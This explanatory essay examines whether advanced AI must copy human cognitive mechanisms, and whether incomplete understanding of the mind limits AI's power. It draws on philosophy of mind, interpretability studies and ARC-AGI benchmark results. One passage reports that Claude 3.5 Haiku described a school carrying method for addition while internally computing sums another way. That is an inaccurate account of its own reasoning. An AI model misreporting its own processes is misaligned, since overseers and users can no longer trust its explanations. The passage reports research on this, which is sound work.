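# Must advanced AI reproduce the mechanisms of human intelligence, and does that limit its power?

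## The two claims and the argument that joins them

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system about as capable as a typical person across most cognitive tasks. Researchers have disagreed since the 1950s about whether such a system would have to work the way a human mind does. Some people argue that this requirement would limit how powerful AI can ever become. If a machine must copy the mind, and nobody fully understands the mind, then perhaps nobody can build a machine that matches it, let alone surpasses it.

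That line of thought contains two claims. The replication claim is that general capability requires reproducing the mechanisms that produce human intelligence. The understanding-limit claim is that an AI system can be no more powerful than its builders' understanding of intelligence allows. A person can hold either claim without the other, and some writers do.

Both claims depend on the distinction between a cognitive function and a cognitive mechanism. A function is something a mind does, such as remembering a name or planning a route, regardless of how it does it. A mechanism is the parts and steps a particular system uses to do it. A pocket calculator and a child with a pencil can both add, but their mechanisms have almost nothing in common. The replication claim is about mechanisms, so a machine that matched human results on every cognitive function by other means would refute it.

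### The argument in four steps

Jaron Lanier, a technologist and author, summed up the argument in one sentence: "We don't yet understand how brains work, so we can't build one." Dylan Love highlighted it in 2014 in *Why We Can't Yet Build True Artificial Intelligence, Explained In One Sentence*. The full argument has three premises and a conclusion.

1. General capability requires reproducing the mechanisms of human intelligence.
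2. People can reproduce a mechanism only as far as they understand it.
3. People understand the mechanisms of human intelligence only in part.
4. So that partial understanding caps the power of AI.

The conclusion goes further than the premises, which support only the claim that nobody can yet build a generally capable machine. Lanier's own sentence includes that "yet". A permanent ceiling requires the further premise that our understanding of the mind will always be partial. A ceiling on power also requires some reason to think that an incomplete copy of the mind would have correspondingly incomplete abilities. The argument does not apply to narrow systems. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go at a superhuman level, is not a counterexample to premise 1, because that premise concerns only general capability.

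Premise 3 looks the safest. As the computing magazine ACM Queue has noted, there is still no comprehensive theory of what intelligence is or how it arises from first principles. Data on the brain are also limited. According to the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025), no method had yet recorded the individual pulses of even 90 per cent of the neurons in any organism's brain at once. But "in part" could describe very different levels of understanding. Subasioglu and Subasioglu (2025), in *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)*, hold that four decades of work have already characterised the mechanisms of cognition, and that the people now building AI do not consult it. They also concede that nobody knows how to build a system that reliably reorganises its own knowledge as people do.

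Subasioglu and Subasioglu's paper is one of the clearest recent defences of attention to mechanisms, but it does not support premise 1. They distinguish human-like intelligence, which works by processes comparable to ours, from human-level intelligence, which performs as well as ours by any process. They call the two logically independent and accept that a system may reach human level by means quite unlike ours. They object that performance-based definitions give engineers no guidance about what to build. They stipulate that "true intelligence" means a certain kind of organisation, whereas premise 1 is a claim about what machines can do, so it needs support from elsewhere.

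Other writers call for an understanding of intelligence but don't require AI to copy the human kind. *Toward the Starting Line* (2017), a paper on engineering human-like AI, grants that the result may look very different from a brain but insists that someone must first discover and digest the underlying principles. In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell took up an old comparison of AI with alchemy and called for a science of intelligence, so that the field could tell what real progress is. Calling for such a science is weaker than claiming that AI's power is limited without it, because a field can make progress without a good theory of what progress is.

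### Where the claims come from

A famous precursor of the replication claim is *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*, a lecture by two founders of AI research, Newell and Simon (1976). It defines a physical symbol system as a machine that holds symbols (physical patterns), combines them into expressions, and runs processes that create, modify, copy and destroy those expressions. The expressions must also stand for things, meaning that, given an expression, the system can affect the object it stands for or behave in ways that depend on that object.

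Newell and Simon proposed that a physical symbol system has the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action. They used "necessary" to mean that any generally intelligent system, people included, will prove on analysis to be a physical symbol system, and "sufficient" to mean that any large enough symbol system could be organised to produce general intelligence.

The "necessary" half of the hypothesis is a coarse version of premise 1. It requires mind and machine to share a broad kind of organisation, which Newell and Simon thought bore a strong family resemblance to every general-purpose computer. A machine could meet that condition and have little else in common with a person. As evidence, they cited programs that modelled human problem solving, some of whose mechanisms came from records of people thinking aloud, and the absence of any specific rival account of how intelligent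 behaviour comes about. The second point is weaker now, because networks trained on data do much that once seemed to need explicit symbol handling. A defender can still reply that these networks will prove on analysis to be symbol systems, and because the hypothesis allows that reply, it is hard to refute.

Turing had raised the opposite possibility a quarter of a century earlier. *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) proposed a test in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell them apart. Turing considered the objection that a machine might fail unfairly because it does something that deserves to be called thinking but is very different from what a person does. He called this objection very strong, but said nobody need worry about it if a machine can nevertheless do well in the test. He gave no example of a different way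 of thinking, and a mere possibility is not evidence against an empirical hypothesis like Newell and Simon's.

### How strong is "must", and for what?

People who say that AI must copy the mind may mean that any other way is inconceivable, physically impossible, or impractical. These three claims need very different evidence.

If the claim is that no alternative is conceivable, one coherent description of an alternative refutes it. Hardly any careful writer defends this version. Newell and Simon, for example, called their hypothesis an empirical generalisation and knew of no way to establish it by logic alone.

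A claim of physical impossibility is harder to refute. Even if we can imagine other mechanisms, the laws of nature might not allow any of them to produce general intelligence. Only a working counterexample would refute this claim, and establishing it would require a good theory of why no counterexample can exist.

The practical version is the most common in current debate. The Algorithmic Bridge's *Why AI Is Doomed Without Neuroscience* reports that a group of prominent researchers, including the neural network pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, concluded that neuroscience should continue to drive AI if the aim is AGI. Gary Marcus, an entrepreneur and critic of deep learning, told a conference that machines need not copy the brain neuron for neuron but would benefit from some features of human thought, such as symbolic representation. At the same event, Danny Lange of the software company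 Unity argued that imitating human thinking could hold machines back. TechTarget's *How far are we from artificial general intelligence?* reports both views, which date from a time when AI systems could do far less than they can now.

If "must" is meant practically, so that copying the brain is merely the best route to advanced AI, the claim can be true one year and false the next. It also supports advice about research budgets, but not the conclusion that AI's power is limited. That conclusion requires at least the physical reading, on which no other route is physically possible.

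The level of AI a claim is about matters as much as how strong the claim is. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) uses "AGI" for roughly the level of the median person and sets a much higher bar for superintelligence. A superintelligent system would reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on a single problem for ten years with 2010 technology, and would do so in perhaps a tenth of the time. Omnipotence, the ability to bring about anything at all, is a higher bar still.

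Writers sometimes equate superintelligence with omnipotence. *Large language models for artificial general intelligence (AGI)* (2025), a survey, rightly warns against taking AGI to mean omniscient and omnipotent machines, but then calls that hypothetical level "artificial super-intelligence". Genewein and colleagues disagree, because the speed of light and the difficulty of some computations would limit a superintelligence too. Proving that AI cannot be omnipotent does not support the understanding-limit claim, because the same limits would apply to a machine whose builders understood it perfectly.

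Premise 1 is most natural when the target is human-level ability. It fits superintelligence poorly, because human mechanisms as they stand produce human-level results, and any ability beyond that must have another source. Genewein and colleagues list faster processing, larger working memory and exact copying of a whole system with its memories among the advantages of digital systems. Engineers could in principle give a reproduced mind those advantages without any better theory of intelligence. So even if premise 1 is true, it does not follow that a limit on understanding keeps machines at or below the human level.

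### Copying without understanding, and the reverse

Reproducing a mechanism and understanding it are separate achievements, and AI research contains work in every combination of the two.

| | Aims at understanding intelligence | Could do largely without that understanding |
|---|---|---|
| **Reproduces human mechanisms** | Cognitive architectures, such as ACT-R | Whole brain emulation |
| **Does not set out to reproduce them** | Theory-led AI, such as AIXI | Today's trained networks, including large language models |

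A cognitive architecture is a program that specifies the lasting structure of a mind, namely its kinds of memory and the processes that work on them. *Enabling Formal Verification in a Common Model of Cognition* (2026) describes ACT-R as both a cognitive architecture and a theory of human cognition. ACT-R keeps knowledge of facts separate from knowledge of how to do things. The designers of Soar, an architecture with roots in Newell and Simon's work, took inspiration from human behaviour, while ACT-R's designers set out to model it.

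Whole brain emulation would mean simulating a scanned brain in detail on a computer. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, argue that this requires a record of the brain's parts and of the local rules by which they change state, but that nobody would need to know why the parts together produce intelligence. If they are right, premise 2 is false as stated, or true only of the parts.

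AIXI is a mathematical definition of an ideal agent, and nothing in it refers to neurons or human memory. The agent first treats every computable environment as a hypothesis about the world, giving exponentially more weight to simpler ones. As observations come in, it revises those weights by Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating probabilities, and chooses the actions with the highest expected long-run reward. No computer can run AIXI exactly. Genewein and colleagues, who include the theory's inventor, Marcus Hutter, admit that it is not the main driver of modern AI, and they think engineers may build a superintelligence before anyone has unified the theory.

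### How developers make a large language model

Large language models belong in the remaining cell because of how developers produce them. Developers start with a neural network, which consists of layers of simple units joined by connections, each with an adjustable strength called its weight. People call the units "neurons", but they only loosely resemble biological neurons, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out. At first the weights are more or less random, so the network outputs gibberish.

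In the first stage, pre-training, developers run enormous amounts of text through the network. At each point the network assigns a probability to every possible next fragment of text. The training program compares this with the fragment that actually follows and computes an error, which is large if the network gave the right answer a low probability. A procedure called gradient descent then nudges every weight in the direction that reduces the error:

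new weight = old weight − step size × slope of the error with respect to that weight

Developers repeat this over billions or trillions of examples, for weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. This produces a base model, which is good at continuing text. In post-training, they train it further, first on chosen examples and then by reinforcement learning, which rewards some outputs and penalises others. The reward may be based on the preferences of human raters or, in mathematics and programming, on a check that the answer is correct. Developers also train recent models to work through a problem in explicit steps before answering.

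Developers choose the network's layout, the training text, the measure of error and the rewards, but they do not write the steps by which the finished model translates a sentence or finds a bug. Training produces those steps, which are spread over a vast number of weights. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in April 2025 that outsiders are often alarmed to learn how little developers understand about the workings of their own systems. In Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard to Understand* (2025), Martin Wattenberg of Harvard compared the work to growing a tomato plant, which a gardener waters and weeds with no idea how it works. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that by September 2026 every leading laboratory had a team trying to work out what its own AI was doing. In 1950 Turing already wanted his definition of a machine to include one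 that works but whose makers cannot satisfactorily describe its operation because they used a largely experimental method.

Developers do understand the training procedure well, and interpretability, the research that tries to work out how a trained network produces its outputs, has explained how models represent some concepts and do some simple tasks. Genewein and colleagues cite two substantial results from AI systems. The systems have constructed a proof that solutions of the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can break down in finite time, and have moved a program of 500,000 lines from one programming language to another in under two weeks.

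Such feats refute premise 1 only if the systems behind them are generally capable and work by mechanisms unlike ours. Both conditions can be challenged, and the next four sections discuss what counts as reproducing a mechanism, which abilities critics find missing in current AI, whether other mechanisms can produce the same abilities, and whether capable systems come to resemble human minds without anyone intending it. The section on whether people can build what they do not understand covers premise 2. The section on arguments that human intelligence cannot be modelled covers premise 3, in the permanent form that a lasting ceiling requires. The two sections after that cover the conclusion itself, one on the idea that human concepts are a ceiling for AI and the other on the limits that would remain with full understanding.

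## What it means to reproduce a cognitive mechanism

People can describe the same mechanism in more or less detail. One account of how someone keeps a phone number in mind might mention only silent repetition, while another might describe the chemistry of single nerve cells. A machine could fit the first account but not the second, so the replication claim means little until its defender specifies a level of detail.

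### Three levels of description

In *Vision* (1982), the neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels of explanation for a system that processes information. The top level is the problem, meaning what the system computes and why that is the right thing to compute. The middle level is the procedure, meaning how the system represents its inputs and outputs and the steps that turn one into the other. The bottom level is the physical machinery that carries out those steps.

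David Marr's example was a cash register. It adds prices, and ordinary expectations about shopping explain why. Buying nothing should add nothing to the bill, and the order of the goods should make no difference. Paying for two piles separately should cost the same as paying for them together, and returning an item should cancel its price. Addition meets these conditions, but multiplication does not. None of this depends on whether the register uses decimal or binary numbers, which is a matter of procedure, or on whether it contains cogs or transistors.

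The levels are loosely connected. Some procedures suit some numerals or some hardware better than others, but there are still many options. Near the end of the book, Marr compared a formula for filtering an image, a piece of retina that he believed roughly carried it out, and a silicon chip that an engineer had built to do the same. He called the three similar at the most general level of description.

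### Adding 36 and 59 in three ways

A schoolchild who adds 36 and 59 on paper starts with the units. Six and nine make 15, so the child writes 5 and carries the 1. Then 3, 5 and the carried 1 make 9, and the answer is 95.

A binary adder, the circuit that adds numbers in a computer chip, represents 36 as 100100 and 59 as 111011. In each column it takes the two digits and any carry from the right, outputs a 1 if an odd number of these are 1s, and passes a carry to the left if at least two are. Here the only carry comes out of the leftmost of the six columns. The result is 1011111, which is 64 + 16 + 8 + 4 + 2 + 1, or 95.

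Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small language model that Anthropic released in October 2024, uses neither method to add 36 and 59. For *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) trained a more readable stand-in for parts of the network, made up of 30 million "features" that often correspond to something recognisable, such as a number ending in 9. They traced how one feature influenced another and found two parallel pathways, one rough and one exact. On the rough pathway, a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60 led to one for a sum near 92. On the exact pathway, the final 6 and 9 activated an entry in a memorised table, which fixed the last digit as 5. The number closest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95.

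When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the school method, including the carried 1. They traced the sum again in this longer exchange and found the same two pathways. In their explanation, the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to add through a different process.

The method gave Lindsey's team satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The stand-in is also an imperfect copy of the model, so the model may use steps that the team missed. But they tested part of the account by intervening in the model. The feature for 6 plus 9 was also active when the model predicted the year in a journal citation. When the team replaced it with the feature for 9 plus 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998.

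Researchers disagree about how orderly such procedures are. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) finds separate circuits for each digit position in a wide range of models, and argues that this is a structured process and more than a collection of rules of thumb. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) describes two camps, one of which can cite networks that add columns and pass on carries.

*MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, looked for the internal state that holds the carried 1 when a model adds. It tested this by moving the supposed carry state from one sum into another and checking whether the answer changed to match. This seemed to work at first, but in those sums the carry always went together with the tens digit of the answer. With randomly chosen sums, which broke that link, the test failed completely.

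Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, may have found what some models use instead. They studied a small open model, Qwen3-4B, as it added three ten-digit numbers. For each column they defined a quantity called the carry potential:

carry potential = (total of the next column to the right) ÷ 10 + (total of the column after that) ÷ 100 + …

In 36 + 59, the ones digits add up to 15, so the tens column has a carry potential of 15 ÷ 10 = 1.5, which rounds down to a carry of 1. The school method needs only the whole number, but the network's internal activity varied smoothly with the carry potential, as if it estimated the potential and then rounded. Its mistakes clustered where the potential was close to a whole number, because a small error in the estimate can change the carry there. The school method gives little reason to expect this cluster, since column totals of 10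 and 18 both carry a 1.

Some small networks add without carrying. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes one that learned to add the way a clock does, starting again after a fixed number. It turns each number into an angle and adds the angles, without breaking the numbers into digits. Large models may do something related, since *Close enough?* (2026) reviews several studies in which they represented numbers partly as waves or along a helix.

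| | Problem | Procedure | Physical machinery |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Schoolchild** | Add two whole numbers | Decimal columns from right to left, carrying the 1 | Brain, hand, pencil and paper |
| **Binary adder** | Add two whole numbers | Binary columns, with a carry from column to column | Transistors |
| **Claude 3.5 Haiku** | Add two whole numbers | A rough estimate in parallel with an exact last digit | Computer chips running a trained network |

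The child, the adder and Claude all match at the level of the problem. Whether they match at the level of the procedure depends on how closely one looks. The child and the adder both work through columns and carry, although they carry at different places and in different number systems. The child and Claude both rely on a memorised table of one-digit sums. At the physical level, Claude runs on chips full of binary adders. These perform an enormous number of additions to run the network, but the network doesn't use them to add 36 and 59 directly.

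### Same answers or same method

The psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn, in *What is Cognitive Science?*, used arithmetic to show that a computer can produce intelligent behaviour in a totally different way from a person. In his terms, two systems are weakly equivalent if they give the same outputs for the same inputs. They are strongly equivalent if they also follow the same procedure, built from the same basic operations. Strongly equivalent systems can be made of different materials.

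It is hard to establish that two systems use the same mechanism. A child who adds on paper leaves a record of the procedure, but most thinking leaves none, so psychologists look for side effects. In the 1960s Saul Sternberg asked people to memorise a short list and then say whether a test item was on it. If people checked the items one by one and stopped at a match, they would find it about halfway through on average, so each extra item would slow a "yes" only half as much as a "no". Longer lists slowed both answers equally, which suggested that people scan the whole list every time. Mistakes can be as informative as timing, and the off-by-one errors that Wen and colleagues studied are evidence of this kind about a machine.

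The philosophical paper *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm* argues that timings and verbal reports cannot decide between rival models of a human procedure unless the models' states correspond to types of brain state. If that is right, showing that a machine does or does not think by a human procedure requires evidence about brains as well as behaviour.

Verbal reports seem to be especially weak evidence of mechanism. People, too, can explain their choices without access to the processes behind them. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) discusses experiments in which people explained choices that the experimenters had manipulated much as they explained choices they had really made. Even an accurate self-description proves little. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a model might correctly call itself a transformer-based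 language model only because its developers trained it to, without inspecting itself.

Defenders of the replication claim still have a good reason to care about procedure, because tests cover only a few of the possible inputs. ELIZA, a chat program from 1966, fitted users' sentences into templates without processing their meaning, yet some users were very hard to convince that it was not human. A shallow method can match human outputs over a narrow range and fail elsewhere. A machine could store the sums of all 10,000 pairs of numbers below 100. But there are 10²⁰ pairs of numbers with up to ten digits, so a machine that adds random examples correctly must have a more general method. This argument shows that general capability requires general procedures, but not that they have to be the human ones. The binary adder's procedure is general and more reliable than the child's.

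### Can one function have many mechanisms?

Multiple realisability is the idea that different physical systems can have the same type of mental state. Hilary Putnam brought it into the philosophy of mind in 1967 to attack the view that each type of mental state is identical to one type of brain state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* recounts his observation that mammals, reptiles and octopuses all seem to feel pain, although their nervous systems differ greatly. If pain were a single type of brain state, they would all have to share it, which Putnam thought almost certainly false. In 1974 Jerry Fodor extended the argument to whole sciences. He argued that psychology and economics group together things that have little in common physically, so nobody should expect to reduce their laws to those of physics.

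Putnam also imagined robots and Martians that could feel pain, but actual cases are better evidence of what nature allows. *Multiple Realizability* (Polger, 2024) gives memory as a possible case. People rely on the hippocampus for it, while bees use very different structures called mushroom bodies.

The main objection, which Lawrence Shapiro put as a dilemma in 2000, is that such cases are rarer than they look. A steel corkscrew and an aluminium one pull corks in the same way, so they don't count as two mechanisms for one function. If two devices do work in importantly different ways, Shapiro argued, they are different kinds of thing, and whatever is true of both will be "numbingly dull", such as that all mousetraps can catch mice. William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale made a related argument in 1999, that one function seems to have many mechanisms because philosophers describe mental states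 coarsely and brain states finely.

Polger reports a disputed example. Experimenters redirected ferrets' optic nerves to the part of the brain that normally handles hearing, and the animals could still see, though much less well than normal ferrets. The rewired area also developed some of the distinctive anatomy of a visual area. So the function differed somewhat from normal vision, and the mechanism was partly the same.

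Shapiro's dilemma matters more to psychology than to the replication claim. He asked whether a function carried out in very different ways can support interesting scientific laws, and AI builders can do without such laws. If a machine and a human expert share only the ability to diagnose illnesses and prove theorems, there may be few interesting laws that cover both, but the machine is no less capable. The claim's defenders have more trouble with the complaint about mismatched detail. The child and the adder share a mechanism if it is described coarsely enough, while no two children do if it is described finely enough. Defenders therefore have to fix the level of detail before looking at what a machine does. The ferret evidence gives them some support, because it hints that performing a function well may require a particular kind of mechanism. Comparisons of networks with brains raise the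 same possibility.

### Measuring results and ignoring mechanisms

In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, cite Marr for the distinction between what a system accomplishes and how it does so. They choose to measure only what it accomplishes, so that they need not favour any particular method of building AI.

They divide cognition into ten faculties. Eight are building blocks:

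- perception
- generation, which means producing speech, text, movements and other outputs
- attention
- learning
- memory
- reasoning
- metacognition, which means knowing about and controlling one's own thinking
- executive functions, such as planning and resisting habitual responses

The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these. Burnell and colleagues expect that a system with a significant weakness in any of the ten would probably fail at some real-world tasks that most people can do.

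Their test has three stages. Evaluators first give the system a broad set of tasks for each faculty. The tasks should isolate particular abilities and stay private so that the system can't have seen the answers in training, and a third party should check them. Next, a large sample of people does the same tasks under the same conditions. They suggest that this sample be representative of adults with at least an upper secondary education. Finally, the evaluators calculate the percentage of people the system outperforms on each faculty. A system above the median on all ten faculties would match at least half of the sample on each, and one at the 99th percentile on all ten would match almost anyone in it.

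Burnell and colleagues exclude mechanisms even when assessing memory. Psychologists often study short-term and long-term memory as separate systems in the brain. Burnell and colleagues note that these systems may have no relevance to AI, and they would test only how well an AI system keeps track of information over time. They think some other aspects of human cognition probably don't matter for machines either. AI systems also have abilities that people lack, such as perceiving their surroundings by LiDAR, which measures distances with laser light.

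The paper's definitions still depend on mechanisms in a few places, though. Its definition of reasoning typically excludes automatic pattern matching, which restricts how a system may reach its conclusions. The paper also raises a concern about tools. A system that searches the internet during a history test demonstrates its ability to search, not its memory. But someone who cares only about correct answers has no obvious reason to object to the search. Evaluators need some view about which procedures are acceptable to decide whether looking something up counts as remembering it. A precise description of a function can therefore include part of the procedure for performing it.

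### Must a machine copy human weaknesses?

People also forget, have biases, get tired and change mood. A system weakly equivalent to a person in the strict sense would reproduce all the effects of these traits on behaviour, including wrong answers. By that standard, even a pocket calculator doesn't match a child who sometimes makes arithmetic mistakes. A psychologist modelling people may need that kind of match, but AGI, as defined here, only needs to be about as capable as a person.

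Burnell and colleagues treat forgetting as both an ability and a failure. Removing outdated, wrong or irrelevant information is an ability because it makes storage and retrieval more efficient, while losing something the system had successfully learned is a failure of memory. So a capable machine should have some way to discard what it no longer needs, but it gains nothing from losing other information at the rate people do.

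A machine can also do without most human biases. A bias that leads people to wrong answers lowers the human score, so a machine can match that score without it. The machine does need to know about people's biases to predict their behaviour well. Any mind that generalises from limited evidence is prone to some error, because even a sensible generalisation can be false, but it need not make the same errors as people.

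Fatigue is the easiest case. Pylyshyn held that biology explains why alcohol slows people's reactions, why lack of sleep makes them irritable and why memory worsens with age. He compared these explanations with an electrical or mechanical explanation of why a calculator prints faintly. A machine made of other materials will have its own faults, such as power failures, and need not reproduce ours.

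Mood is a harder case because it may serve a useful function. Anxiety after a loss, for example, might make a person more careful the next time. A machine would then need something with the same effect, but this could be an adjustable threshold that has nothing else in common with anxiety. The DeepMind taxonomy includes expressing emotion in speech and reasoning about the emotions of others, and a system might do both without having moods. Someone who thinks only a real mood could serve the function of mood is making a claim about procedure or physical machinery, and needs to argue for it.

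### What the claim requires at each level

If the replication claim is only about which problems a system can solve, it is nearly true by definition for human-level AGI, which must be able to do most of what a typical person can. The definition doesn't fully guarantee it, because "most" allows some gaps and people may disagree about what counts as a function and what counts as a procedure.

At the level of procedure, the claim is that no other set of steps could produce the same range of abilities. At the physical level, it is that only machinery like the brain's could. Either claim could be false, and definitions cannot settle whether it is. The addition example shows that several procedures can compute one narrow function, but perhaps only one kind can produce general capability by combining learning, planning and reasoning in a single system.

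The argument for a limit on AI's power needs one of these lower readings, because people already know a good deal about which problems human minds can solve. They mainly lack knowledge of the procedures and the machinery. A defender can't establish a limit by supporting premise 1 with the observation that any general intelligence must be able to remember, plan and learn, and premise 3 with how little anyone knows about the brain. The observation is about functions, while the ignorance is about mechanisms.

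## Abilities that current AI is said to lack

A defender of the replication claim needs a reason to think that no other procedures or machinery could produce general capability. The usual argument starts with a task that people do easily and AI systems do badly. The defender identifies the mechanism that lets people do it, points out that AI systems don't have that mechanism, and concludes that engineers will have to build it in.

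### The argument from a missing ability

Written out in steps, the argument is:

1. A certain ability is essential to general capability.
2. People have this ability because of a particular mechanism.
3. Current AI systems lack that mechanism.
4. So engineers must build the mechanism in before AI can be generally capable.

The conclusion does not follow, because the premises show only that the human mechanism is enough to produce the ability, and another mechanism might be enough too. For example, people judge distance partly by comparing the views from their two eyes. A car that measures distance with a laser makes no such comparison, yet it can be more accurate than its driver.

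The argument can go wrong in other ways too. A system might be generally capable without the ability if a tool or another strength compensates. It might also have acquired the mechanism in training, without anyone building it in. A failed test shows only that the system did badly at the time, though critics often infer from it that a mechanism is missing.

A critic can repair the argument by adding that no other mechanism produces the ability. A long run of failures by systems without the mechanism would support this claim, especially if systems with it succeeded. The repaired argument implies that systems without the mechanism will keep failing, and enough time has passed to check this for several well-known versions of the argument.

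### Core knowledge, symbols and models of the world

*Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (Brenden Lake, Tomer Ullman and colleagues, 2017) compared people with a DeepMind network that had learned to play Atari video games. The network had practised each game for about 924 hours, while the professional player who set the human benchmark had practised for about two. In Frostbite, where the player hops across ice floes to build an igloo, the network scored less than a tenth as much as the human. A person who had learned Frostbite could switch at once to a new goal, such as getting the lowest possible score, while the network would have needed retraining.

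Lake and colleagues attributed much of this difference to causal models, which represent why things happen, not just which things tend to occur together. They also stressed an early grasp of physics and of other minds, and compositionality, the ability to build new ideas from familiar parts. They wanted AI to have these ingredients but took no firm position on whether people are born with them or learn them in infancy. Their claim is therefore compatible with a machine that learns them in training.

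François Chollet, then an engineer at Google, objected to measuring intelligence by skill at all. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he argued that developers can buy skill at almost any task with enough training data. He defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. Much simplified, his formula is:

intelligence = average over tasks of (skill reached × difficulty of generalising) ÷ (built-in knowledge + experience)

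For a fair comparison with people, Chollet wanted machines to start from the same "core knowledge", developmental psychology's term for an infant's basic grasp of objects, agents with goals, numbers and shapes. He designed a set of puzzles, now called ARC-AGI-1, that require little other knowledge. The solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. The rule might be to fill every closed shape with yellow. Chollet wrote that no existing machine-learning technique seemed able to tackle the test.

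Marcus argued at length for symbolic representation in *The Next Decade in AI* (2020). In one of his demonstrations, from the 1990s, he trained a simple network to copy binary numbers but showed it only even ones, which all end in 0. When he gave it an odd number, it changed the final 1 to a 0. A person would have grasped the rule "output = input", in which "input" is a variable that can stand for any number. Marcus concluded that robust intelligence requires machinery for manipulating symbols and variables, as well as a good deal of prior knowledge. Ordinary computer programs also have such machinery, so his proposal requires much less than a copy of the mind.

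LeCun's *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022) emphasises world models, which predict what will happen next given the present situation and a possible action. An agent can use such a model to evaluate actions before taking any. LeCun suggested that teenagers can learn to drive in about 20 hours because they already have a good model of how objects move. His design predicts an abstract summary of the next moment, leaving out unpredictable details such as the flutter of leaves. In an interview the same year, he gave the example of someone pushing a table with an object on it. He believed that no text explains that the object moves with the table, and that even a "GPT-5000" trained on text would never learn it.

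Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in September 2025 that large language models learn what a person would say rather than what will happen. He also complained that they stop learning once developers release them. He wants continual learning, in which a system retains what it learns from new experience without losing old abilities. This is hard for neural networks because training on new material changes the weights that store the old, which can erase what the network had learned. But Sutton does not think AI must copy people. He told Patel that understanding a squirrel would get us most of the way to understanding human intelligence, and in his best-known essay, *The Bitter Lesson*, he warns against building human knowledge into machines.

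### Emotion as a guide to value

The neuroscientist Antonio Damasio made the classic case that good decisions depend on emotion in *Descartes' Error* (1994). A patient he called Elliot had lost tissue at the front of his brain to a tumour and its removal. Elliot still did well on intelligence tests, but he deliberated endlessly over trivial choices and made disastrous business decisions. He also seemed to feel very little. Damasio proposed that bodily feelings, which he called somatic markers, normally label options as good or bad based on past outcomes, and that these labels eliminate most options before deliberation starts.

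Antoine Bechara, Damasio and colleagues (1994) tested such patients with a card game. Two of the four decks paid $100 a card but had penalties that led to a net loss of $250 for every ten cards. The other two paid $50 a card and produced a net gain of $250 for every ten. Healthy players gradually moved to the $50 decks, while the patients kept choosing the $100 decks. In a 1997 follow-up, healthy players began to sweat slightly before reaching for a bad deck, apparently before they knew it was bad. Tiago Maia and James McClelland (2004) questioned players more carefully and found that they usually knew which decks were bad by the time they were choosing well, so sweating might accompany good decisions without guiding them.

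Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, brought a similar patient into the debate about AI in an interview with Patel in November 2025. The man could still solve puzzles but took hours to choose his socks. Sutskever suggested that emotions may do for people something like what a value function does in reinforcement learning. A value function estimates the total reward that a learner can expect from its present situation, *s*:

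V(s) = expected value of (r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …)

Here r₁, r₂ and so on are the coming rewards, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes distant rewards count for less. After each step, the learner compares its old estimate with the reward *r* it has just received and its estimate for the new situation, *s′*:

new V(s) = old V(s) + step size × (r + γV(s′) − old V(s))

Suppose a chess program's value function estimates a 50 per cent chance of winning, then lowers the estimate to 10 per cent after the program blunders its queen. The program can learn from that drop immediately that the move was bad. Without a value function, it would learn only at the end that it had lost, and it would need many more games to work out which moves were at fault.

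Sutskever added that a learner without a value function can do everything that a learner with one can, only more slowly. On that view, emotion makes learning more efficient but isn't required for general capability. A value function also doesn't have to involve feeling. AlphaGo's was a network that output a single number for each board position.

Damasio would want more than that number. In 2019, he and Kingson Man proposed that engineers build robots that have soft, vulnerable bodies and must keep themselves in working order, so that something would be at stake for them. But Elliot's case shows only what happens when part of a human decision-making system fails. It doesn't show that a machine with a different design would need the same part, just as an electric car doesn't need the alternator that a petrol car soon stops without. As with mood, the burden of proof is on those who think that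 only a real feeling could guide decisions in this way.

### How the predictions have fared

Chollet's puzzles have produced the clearest record, and for years the results seemed to support him. GPT-3 solved none of them in 2020, and GPT-4o, a far larger investment, solved about 5 per cent in 2024. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7 per cent by reasoning at length about each puzzle. A harder set, ARC-AGI-2, followed in 2025, and the best of 1,455 teams in that year's low-budget competition scored 24 per cent on it.

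ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with small games that have no instructions. The player has to explore, work out the goal and plan how to reach it. At launch, every frontier model scored below 1 per cent. By 24 July the top score was 30.2 per cent, achieved by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 (ARC Prize, *Claude Opus 5*, 2026). By late November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 had scored 98.5 per cent on ARC-AGI-1, 95.8 per cent on ARC-AGI-2 and 100 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, according to the leaderboard in ARC Prize's *Results*.

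ARC Prize, the organisation behind these tests, wrongly predicted that AI systems would need much more trial and error than people, even once they could finish the games. Its *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model from September 2026, with about 500 members of the public. The baseline for each level was the median number of actions among the people who completed it. Astra used fewer actions than this baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average.

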